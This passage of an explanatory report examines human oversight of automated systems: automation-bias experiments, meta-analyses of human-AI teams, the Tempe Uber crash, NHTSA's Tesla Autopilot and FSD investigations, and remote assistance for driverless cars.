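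On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable at announcing events and at giving the right instruction. Their sense of who was responsible for watching the gauges and waypoints seems to have mattered more. Students who felt that the aid had taken over this responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Telling supervisors that a machine is fallible may therefore do little good if they already believe it and still leave the watching to the machine.

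The aid still improved performance overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked, it raised the number of correct responses from 72 to 83. On the 12 where it failed, the number fell from about 12 to fewer than 6. If those rates held at other levels of reliability, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on roughly one event in five. They would probably not hold exactly, since people would trust a worse aid less. These totals also count every event equally, and an aid that helps with routine events could still do harm overall if it failed at dangerous moments.

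### Training, expertise and a second person

Skitka's second experiment tested several obvious ways to reduce errors on 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others were told that they had to. A third group was also told to check every instruction, and was taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with each instruction.

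None of these measures reduced errors of omission. Only the lesson about the errors reduced errors of commission, from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, so students who had the lesson still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. The order to check everything and the word on the screen made no reliable difference. The word's failure is perhaps unsurprising, since it appeared on every instruction and so gave no clue about which one to check.

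Adding a second person did not help either, though the co-pilot had to do 75 multiplication problems as well as watch for events. People also tend to try less hard when they share a task. Skitka cites a study in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A second reviewer who has no other work and doesn't know the first reviewer's answer might do better.

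The students were earning course credit and had no passengers, but professionals show automation bias too. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. That is a little too strong if it means that training is useless, because Skitka's lesson removed about a third of the commission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people neglect an automated task mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they usually do for a busy supervisor. Dermatologists also became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer, in research from 2020 that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts.

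### When people reject the machine

People can also trust a machine too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Participants could tie their payment to their own forecasts or to those of a statistical model. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. They forgave a human forecaster's errors more readily than the model's.

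In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. These participants chose the model much more often, and a small permitted change had nearly the same effect as a large one. This is useful to a company that wants its staff to accept good advice, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because a person may feel in control of a machine while having too little power to correct a large error.

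Reliance can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that when Kentucky's judges received a tool that scored defendants' risk, they at first adjusted to its recommendations and then drifted back, as Stevenson documented in 2018. A trial of a few weeks would have shown only the initial adjustment.

Experienced staff can sometimes tell when a machine is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A software tool gave them a risk score for each call, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a manager's approval to overrule it, though they did not resist every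 wrong score.

The screeners may have done so much better than Skitka's students because they had to use their own information, from the caller's account and the family's records, to make a decision on every call. The students had accurate gauges too, but with the aid running they could get through most of the session without looking at them. The screeners also knew the job, and some of the wrong scores may have looked implausible to them. These explanations are guesses, since nobody ran the two groups through the same task, but they fit Bainbridge's view that people keep their judgement by using it.

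### Does the pair beat the machine alone?

Single experiments can support either worry, so combining many of them is more informative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

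On average, combinations of a person and an AI system did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI system, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46, but when the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse, by 0.54.

One research team tested people on two tasks in which the AI system was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds from photographs were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the system. Choosing at random between their own answers and the system's would have left them between 73% and 81%, so they cannot have been doing that. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the system, which was less accurate than the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling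 when to trust the machine than people who are bad at it.

This is awkward for oversight, because companies tend to automate the tasks at which machines outperform people. But the pooled result doesn't show that removing the supervisor would be safer. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is closer to a content reviewer's work than a driver's. The studies mostly measured overall accuracy or quality, so a supervisor who prevented one disaster but spoiled a few routine answers would have counted as making performance worse.

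The newest evidence covers generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and its October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI system by itself. The studies were almost entirely different from those in the 2024 review, so the pattern does not seem to be limited to older software. The 2024 review had found a hint of gains when people and machines created something together, such as a text or an image, and losses when they chose among set options. Most supervisors' decisions are choices among set options, such as whether to remove a post or whether to brake.

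### Overseeing a discriminatory recommendation

Unlike the flight simulator, where the gauges showed who was right, a supervisor's work to prevent discrimination offers no such check, and any single decision may look reasonable. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals could do this job in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

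About a third of the professionals decided without help. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" one that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade.

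The professionals followed both systems equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion. The generic system still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither sex, and those with the generic system favoured men. The generic system also led professionals to discriminate against Italians.

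A person can decide largely independently of a machine and still pass on its bias. If recommendations change only one decision in 20, but always in favour of men, the effect over thousands of applications is large. The professionals also had their own preferences, which influenced their choices about as much with an AI system as without one, so making the software fair did not remove the human bias.

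The payment scheme complicates the result, because most participants would have earned more by following either system throughout. The generic system also predicted performance more accurately than the fair one. A professional who knowingly accepted a discriminatory recommendation may therefore have been doing what the payment rewarded. If anything, this makes the experiment more realistic. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. In the terms Sterz and colleagues use for supervisors, the participants lacked fitting intentions as much as knowledge.

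The systems were small statistical models that the researchers had trained on 528 people, and the experiment took place in the summer of 2023, so it tests how people respond to a biased grade rather than to a modern AI system's fluent arguments. By contrast, recruiters in a later study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), improved on an AI system's biased recommendations. The recommendations scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, and the shortlists that recruiters made from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without recommendations scored 0.813, so supervision closed most of the gap but not all of it. The fairest results may have come when recruiters reviewed the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

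The two studies are compatible if the outcome depends on which way people lean. Recruiters whose own choices are fairer than the machine's will make its results fairer, even without meaning to. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study favoured women when deciding alone, but too weakly to offset the generic system's strong bias towards men. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Centre's EU Policy Lab, recommends that organisations monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and give decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases. Both recommendations are sensible, though the experiment did not test them.

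### Which remedies work?

Designers often try to help supervisors by showing the reasons for a machine's answer or its level of confidence. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither made a significant difference to how well people and machines performed together. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but not with larger improvements over whichever was better alone, the person or the AI system. These comparisons are between different experiments, which also differed in other ways. An explanation can make both right and wrong answers easier to accept. Supervisors need help telling the two apart, and many explanations do not provide it.

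Another approach is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer, as Sterz and colleagues recommend. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of interrupting quick agreement, making people wait for the answer and making them ask for it. In an experiment with 199 participants, the three designs, taken together, reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with simply showing an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which suggests workplaces would come under pressure to remove them.

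Deciding before consulting the machine can also backfire. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. A driver in motion has no time to decide first and then check the machine.

Some missed targets are slips that people would correct if they could. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) describes searchers who grew so used to answering "nothing there" that they responded too fast. When they could go back and correct their last response, many of the misses disappeared. Content reviewers could easily be given an undo button, but it would not help a reviewer who never saw the target.

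Employers can also make errors less rare by planting test cases. Bainbridge warned against making the machine itself fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it. Test cases avoid this problem, but they may not make people more accurate. When Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, added them to a simulated screening task, people changed their threshold for reporting a tumour but did not become convincingly better at telling tumours from healthy tissue than under the existing system of two readers. The change in threshold could still be useful where misses are much worse than false alarms.

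Dividing a task between people and machines may improve results more than changing what the screen shows. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned each a separate part of the task in advance. On average, people and machines together did better than either alone, but with so few experiments this could easily have been chance. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results against both standards. The researchers treat this as something to test in further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

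Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if managers found that idea laughable. Such practice maintains operators' skill to take over and some knowledge of how the process behaves. It costs more as the machine improves, because ordinary work gives operators fewer chances to learn. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

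## Can a driver supervise a car that mostly drives itself?

Millions of drivers now do the job that Bainbridge described in control rooms, without an operator's training and often at motorway speed. In the filing for its December 2023 recall of Autopilot software, Tesla stated that while the car steers itself, drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, stay attentive to the road, and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. The filing accompanies *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a crash analysis by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Some other carmakers let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways, but still require them to watch the road.

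These systems are all partial automation (Level 2), so the driver cannot count on being alerted to take over, whereas a Level 3 system must issue an alert. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems in Europe and several other markets, generally requires the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds after the alert before it starts to bring itself to a stop. A Level 3 driver therefore usually has a known amount of time to respond, while a Level 2 driver's time depends on the hazard.

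### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of takeover time, the time between a request or need for human control and the person's first effective action. Most of the studies used driving simulators. The average was about 2.7 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels about 29 metres every second, so before the driver does anything it covers

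29.06 m/s × 2.7 s ≈ 78 metres

Braking hard on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, then takes another 60 metres. To stop short of a stationary lorry, the average driver therefore has to start responding about 139 metres away, or 4.8 seconds before the car would hit it.

Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they were not holding a device or doing a task that took their eyes off the road. Alerts they could hear or feel also produced faster responses than purely visual alerts or no alert. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. People who had already been through one takeover in the same experiment were quicker the next time. This suggests that average takeover times are shorter in the laboratory than on the road, because volunteers in a simulator half expect something to go wrong, while a commuter may go months without an emergency.

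Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that they had pooled the mean of each experimental condition, so individual drivers could have taken much longer than the average to take over. They added that collisions come from those outliers. Conditions with slower averages also had a wider spread. A car that gives everyone the average amount of time would give many drivers too little.

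A driver who takes over quickly may still steer poorly at first. In a 2014 simulator study, *Transition to manual*, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds switched off the automation and measured how steadily drivers then held their lane. Their steering took around 35 to 40 seconds to settle, during which a car at 65 mph travels at least a kilometre. It was steadier when the automation switched off at regular, predictable intervals than when it switched off because the driver had looked away for too long. The ten seconds that Level 3 drivers get would be enough for most people to take the wheel, but perhaps not to steer well through roadworks.

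### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was walking a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, had been working in the car for about 19 minutes. Vasquez was a paid test operator, but had much the same task as a driver using partial automation.

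The investigation behind NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg but did not identify a pedestrian |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switched repeatedly between classes such as vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
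| 1.5 | It planned to steer around what it had classed as a stationary object |
| 1.2 | It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, and held back any hard braking |
| 0.2 | It began a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel, which switched the system off |

The software lost most of its time by repeatedly reclassifying Herzberg. *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software reset its tracking each time it changed her label, so it never calculated that she was heading into the car's lane. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

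When the software finally predicted a collision, two safeguards that might have made it less severe were unavailable. Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking, which, according to Streetsblog USA, the company considered incompatible with its own system at the time. Uber's software also suppressed extreme braking and steering for one second after it detected an emergency, because the engineers wanted to avoid violent reactions to false alarms and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. But the alert reached Vasquez a fifth of a second before impact, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

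An earlier alert might have given Vasquez time to stop. The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her. A driver with the average takeover time could have stopped it in about 80 metres. But an alarm for every object the software could not classify would have gone off constantly, and Vasquez might soon have learned to ignore it.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Vasquez first told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display and that neither of her phones was in use before the crash. The interior camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she "had placed her cell phone", according to the final findings quoted by Bus and Motorcoach News. Records showed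 that the phone had been streaming a television talent show. Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reported, while a competitor, Cruise, still used two. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Managers could have reviewed footage from the interior cameras to check whether operators were watching the road, but they seldom did.

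Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Vasquez had causal power because the brake pedal worked, and she could have seen the road by looking up. Her self-control failed, in a job that made it hard to sustain. Uber had the means to notice that failure but neglected them.

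Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, which would have protected her even if the operator had never looked up.

### How a car checks its driver

Carmakers now automate some of the checking that Uber's managers neglected. The older method measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. A resting hand adds a little weight or resistance, which a sensor in the steering system registers. If the sensor registers nothing for a set time, the car shows a message, then adds sounds, and finally switches the feature off or slows down. This method is cheap because power steering already needs such a sensor. But because the sensor detects only force, a hand that rests too lightly or evenly may trigger a warning, while a weight hung from the rim can register as a hand. A driver reading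 a phone with one hand on the wheel also passes the check. Some cars have wheels that detect touch instead, so the driver doesn't need to tug at the rim, but these wheels can't detect where the driver is looking.

Camera systems film the driver's face, and software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and how far the eyelids are open. It starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road. Infrared light lets the camera work at night. Sunglasses, a low hat or a covered lens can defeat it, and many systems have no view of the driver's hands. No camera can reliably detect a driver who is looking straight at a stopped lorry while thinking about something else, because gaze is evidence only that the driver could have noticed the lorry.

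In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems. It checked whether each system monitored both the driver's gaze and hands, gave rapid and escalating alerts, and responded safely when the driver ignored them. It rated 11 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good.

### What weeks of use do to drivers

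Drivers change as they get used to a car, so a road test of an hour or two would miss much of the problem. The IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for about a month and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation feature, and ten had a car with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but leaves steering to the driver. By the end, the Pilot Assist drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they had been at the beginning. Once they were used to the feature, they were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel with it on as when they drove manually. Ten drivers are too few for precise estimates, but the increase in disengagement is what research on vigilance would predict.

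Drivers also learn how the warnings work. In a later IIHS study, published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with it on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. For roughly half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, but apparently not firmly enough for the car to detect it. Over the month, drivers got better at responding to the first warning before it escalated. They also looked away from the road and did things other than driving more often in the seconds around each warning, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner once it stopped.

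The warnings changed drivers' behaviour, but mostly drivers learned how to stop the warnings. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, was fairly hopeful that if drivers adapt so readily to what a car requires, a car that requires the right thing might make them attentive. The study didn't test that, and drivers can also learn the limits of a gaze camera, such as how long they can look down before the timer runs out.

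### Autopilot and the recall

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. The feature combines cruise control with steering and is intended for motorways, though drivers could switch it on elsewhere. By August 2023 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set many aside because another driver was at fault, the feature was not fully on, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, a person or an object in its path. Thirteen of those crashes killed a total of 14 people.

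For 109 of these frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The last two columns below apply the earlier stopping calculation to its figures, as though every car had been travelling at 65 mph towards something stationary:

| Time hazard was visible | Crashes | Distance at 65 mph | Could the average takeover stop the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
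| 10 seconds or more | 19 | At least 291 m | Yes |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 145 to 291 m | Yes |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 58 to 145 m | Only from about 4.8 seconds |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | Under 58 m | No |

Even late braking can save a life. At 65 mph, a driver who sees a hazard two seconds away and brakes hard after one second would hit it at about 47 mph. But in 82% of the 135 incidents for which the agency had the relevant data, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. They had still satisfied Tesla's monitoring, which then relied heavily on the steering wheel. One such crash, in Florida in 2019, killed Naibel Benavides and led to a jury verdict against Tesla in 2025.

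In another 55 crashes in NHTSA's detailed analysis, the driver had turned the wheel far enough to cancel the automatic steering, apparently without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Forty-three of these crashes happened within five seconds of the steering being cancelled. Autopilot resisted small steering corrections and switched its steering off if the driver pushed harder, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving. Other makers' systems tested by the agency paused while the driver steered and then resumed. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on drivers with such a permissive system.

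Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars for a software update. The update enlarged the warnings on some models and made the checks stricter just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and also near traffic lights and stop signs off the motorway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose the feature for a week. The update also added a setting that let drivers start both steering and cruise control with a single pull of the stalk and cancel both by turning the wheel. This setting addressed the confusion directly, but owners of cars already on the road had to find it in a menu and turn it on.

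Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) listed 20 crashes in updated cars, including nine frontal ones. Twenty crashes among two million cars cannot show that the update failed, because even a good remedy would not prevent every crash. Stronger evidence comes from the agency's own tests, in which engineers covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. They also found that a driver could reverse the single-pull setting while driving.

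By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars, or nearly 99%, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The recall was very successful by the usual measure, the share of cars updated, but that measure doesn't show whether the update fixed the defect, which was that drivers were not watching the road.

### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's more capable product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles junctions, traffic lights and city streets. It is still partial automation, but some of its failures may leave even an attentive driver too little time to react, which makes them a harder problem than Autopilot's.

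In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes, in which Tesla's FSD appeared to have broken traffic laws. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that drove through red lights, some after stopping fully, and cars that moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. A driver whose car has stopped correctly at a red light has good reason to relax, and then has to react when it sets off again. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. The agency set out to examine whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", so the investigation covers the car's behaviour as well as the driver's attention. In December 2025 it sent Tesla a detailed request for information.

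Another investigation, which began in October 2024, concerns sun glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras FSD relies on. The software is supposed to detect the impairment and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the agency found that the software either failed to detect the problem or alerted the driver too late, in some cases immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars and added six more incidents for study. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* described this as the stage that typically precedes a recall, and counted three concurrent federal investigations of FSD.

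Other inquiries have ended in Tesla's favour. In April 2026 NHTSA closed its investigation of a feature that lets owners summon a parked car, after finding only low-speed incidents and adequate software fixes (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*). In July it closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 cars because, it said, the demonstrated hazard was low (Reuters, 2026, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*).

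Individual crashes are hard to interpret from public records. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported on a crash that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla had redacted parts of its data on the crash. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in similarly redacted federal records. But "engaged" may mean only that the feature was on at some point shortly before the crash. In its 2024 request to Tesla, the agency used a window of 30 seconds. After a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a woman in June 2026, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026).

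### Better monitoring, or no supervising driver?

Advocates of better driver monitoring base much of their case on NHTSA's figures. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, long enough for an ordinary driver who was looking ahead to respond. Other carmakers had already built systems that kept the driver's hands involved. The advocates therefore attribute Autopilot's crashes to one company's poor design, and argue that a gaze camera, prompt alerts and steering shared with the driver would prevent many of them.

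The opposing case rests on the other 50 crashes, in which drivers had less time to react, and on the red lights and lane changes in the FSD investigation. A camera that makes drivers look at the road doesn't give them another two seconds to react. In 2013 Google had its own employees supervise cars that mostly drove themselves, and filmed some of them napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 mph. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, said in 2017 that this was why it had given up on cars that hand control back to a driver and decided to build ones that would never need to.

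Some people who want to abolish the role of supervising driver would leave the driving to the human and let software intervene only in emergencies. IIHS research is consistent with this approach. It has found that automatic emergency braking roughly halves the rate at which cars hit the one in front, whereas its 2024 studies of Nissan and BMW cars found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents additional crashes. Others would remove the driver. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles the company's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected of human drivers on similar roads. Those cars stay within chosen cities and can get help from remote staff, so the figure doesn't show that cars in general could safely go without a driver. In September 2026 Tesla also put a few driverless Cybercabs,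 which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of how the company had certified them.

Tesla also argues that supervised driving is already safer than driving unaided, citing the miles its cars travel between crashes. This comparison is weak because Tesla's published rates typically count only crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Drivers also tend to use these features on easier roads. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) asked the regulator to act on a Reuters investigation that found Tesla's safety statistics misleading. The crash files are skewed in the opposite direction because they omit every time a driver took over and no crash followed.

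Monitoring drivers seems well worth having in cars already on the road, because many of the recorded crashes developed slowly and in plain view. That is a weaker reason to design the next generation around a supervising driver. If engineers fix the common and visible failures first, the remaining ones will be rarer and perhaps more sudden, and drivers will have even less reason to expect them. Better data could change that judgement. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage its cars had covered on Autopilot, with and without the recall update. Comparing those figures with crash counts for the same weeks would test more directly than the simulator studies do whether stricter monitoring prevents crashes.

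## What do remote staff decide for driverless vehicles?

Remote staff resolve some of the situations that a driverless car's software cannot handle alone. The companies call these staff advisers, but some critics think their advice amounts to driving. Waymo's 17 February 2026 letter to Senator Markey contains the most detailed public account of their work.

### From question to answer

A Waymo car can request help if, for example, its software cannot tell whether a lorry half blocking its lane is parked. Waymo says a car may also request help as an extra check when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that kind of task. The tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

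The car stays in control while it waits for the assistant's advice, whether it is moving or stopped, and keeps trying to resolve the situation itself. According to Waymo, it finds an answer before the assistant does in the "vast majority" of cases. After a request, the advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the assistant needs to look at the scene and respond.

When the advice arrives, the software checks it against what the sensors currently show, then uses it, delays it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the assistant proposed rejoining the traffic, and the car did so. If the connection is too poor to continue, the car should find a safe place to pull over. A more senior team in the United States deals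 with collisions, the police and towing.

The assistants' answers therefore matter most in cases the software has failed to resolve within a few seconds. Waymo argues that people can learn little about its software from the raw number of requests, because so many need no answer. That is reasonable, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan, and Waymo kept that confidential too. That proportion affects how many wrong answers cars act on. Waymo was providing about 400,000 trips a week. If, for illustration, one trip in ten included an answer that the car acted on, assistants who were right 99.9% of the time would still give about 40 wrong answers a week.

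### Who may move the vehicle?

Tesla's remote staff also wait for requests from the car or a passenger, and connect only when the company's software assigns them a case. They have more power once they connect. They can move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems, change its destination and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says the software checks the connection's quality before accepting commands. The company says it allows remote driving so that staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

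Aurora, by contrast, gives nobody outside its driverless trucks control of the steering, brakes or accelerator, so an intruder on the network cannot use them either. If a remote specialist fails to answer a request, the truck has to remain safe on its own, for example by pulling off the motorway. Without remote driving, a stuck vehicle may have to wait for someone to reach it. Motional, which develops robotaxis, says it may send field staff when remote advice does not resolve a problem.

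The table draws on the companies' letters and on figures that Senator Edward J. Markey's office obtained in follow-up correspondence. Delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote centre.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
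| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds |
| Motional | Approve or suggest paths | Nevada | 300 milliseconds to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Advise, send commands, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad |
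| Zoox | Assess scenes, suggest paths | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

The questions also change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, the share was about 6%, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These percentages don't show how much work remains, but they fit Bainbridge's observation that people get the tasks engineers have not yet automated.

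Working hours also differ. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days at a time. May Mobility's agents work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both companies keep phones and other distractions away from the desks. Neither letter includes error rates, so it is impossible to tell whether the shorter shifts produce better answers.

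### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. The bus was facing west on East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes each way, no barrier between the two directions and a 35 mph speed limit. It was daylight, and the road was dry. The Waymo was coming the other way and, according to the NTSB, was the first vehicle to stop. Several human drivers passed the bus before the Waymo did.

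Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it before the Waymo sent a query on whether this was "a school bus with active signals". Another car passed on the Waymo's right before the assistant in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo moved off with the bus's stop arms still out, and the car behind followed.

The NTSB has established that the remote assistant's answer was wrong and that the car moved off after receiving it, but has not yet determined the probable cause. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), therefore goes further than the investigators have. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't describe what the assistant could see or how long the assistant looked. It is also unclear what the assistant believed, because "no" would be a correct answer to the question as worded if the vehicle were not a school bus, or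 if it were one with its signals off.

The car's ability to reject bad advice should have been a second safeguard. Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances about this ability, and the doubt seems justified when the car requests help because its own evidence is unclear. Software can reject a path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is much less able to reject an answer when it lacks clear evidence of its own. If the Waymo software could not interpret the bus's signals with confidence, it had little basis for overruling the assistant. If it could, and requested help only as an extra check, the car should have stayed where it was. The NTSB's account does not establish which of these happened.

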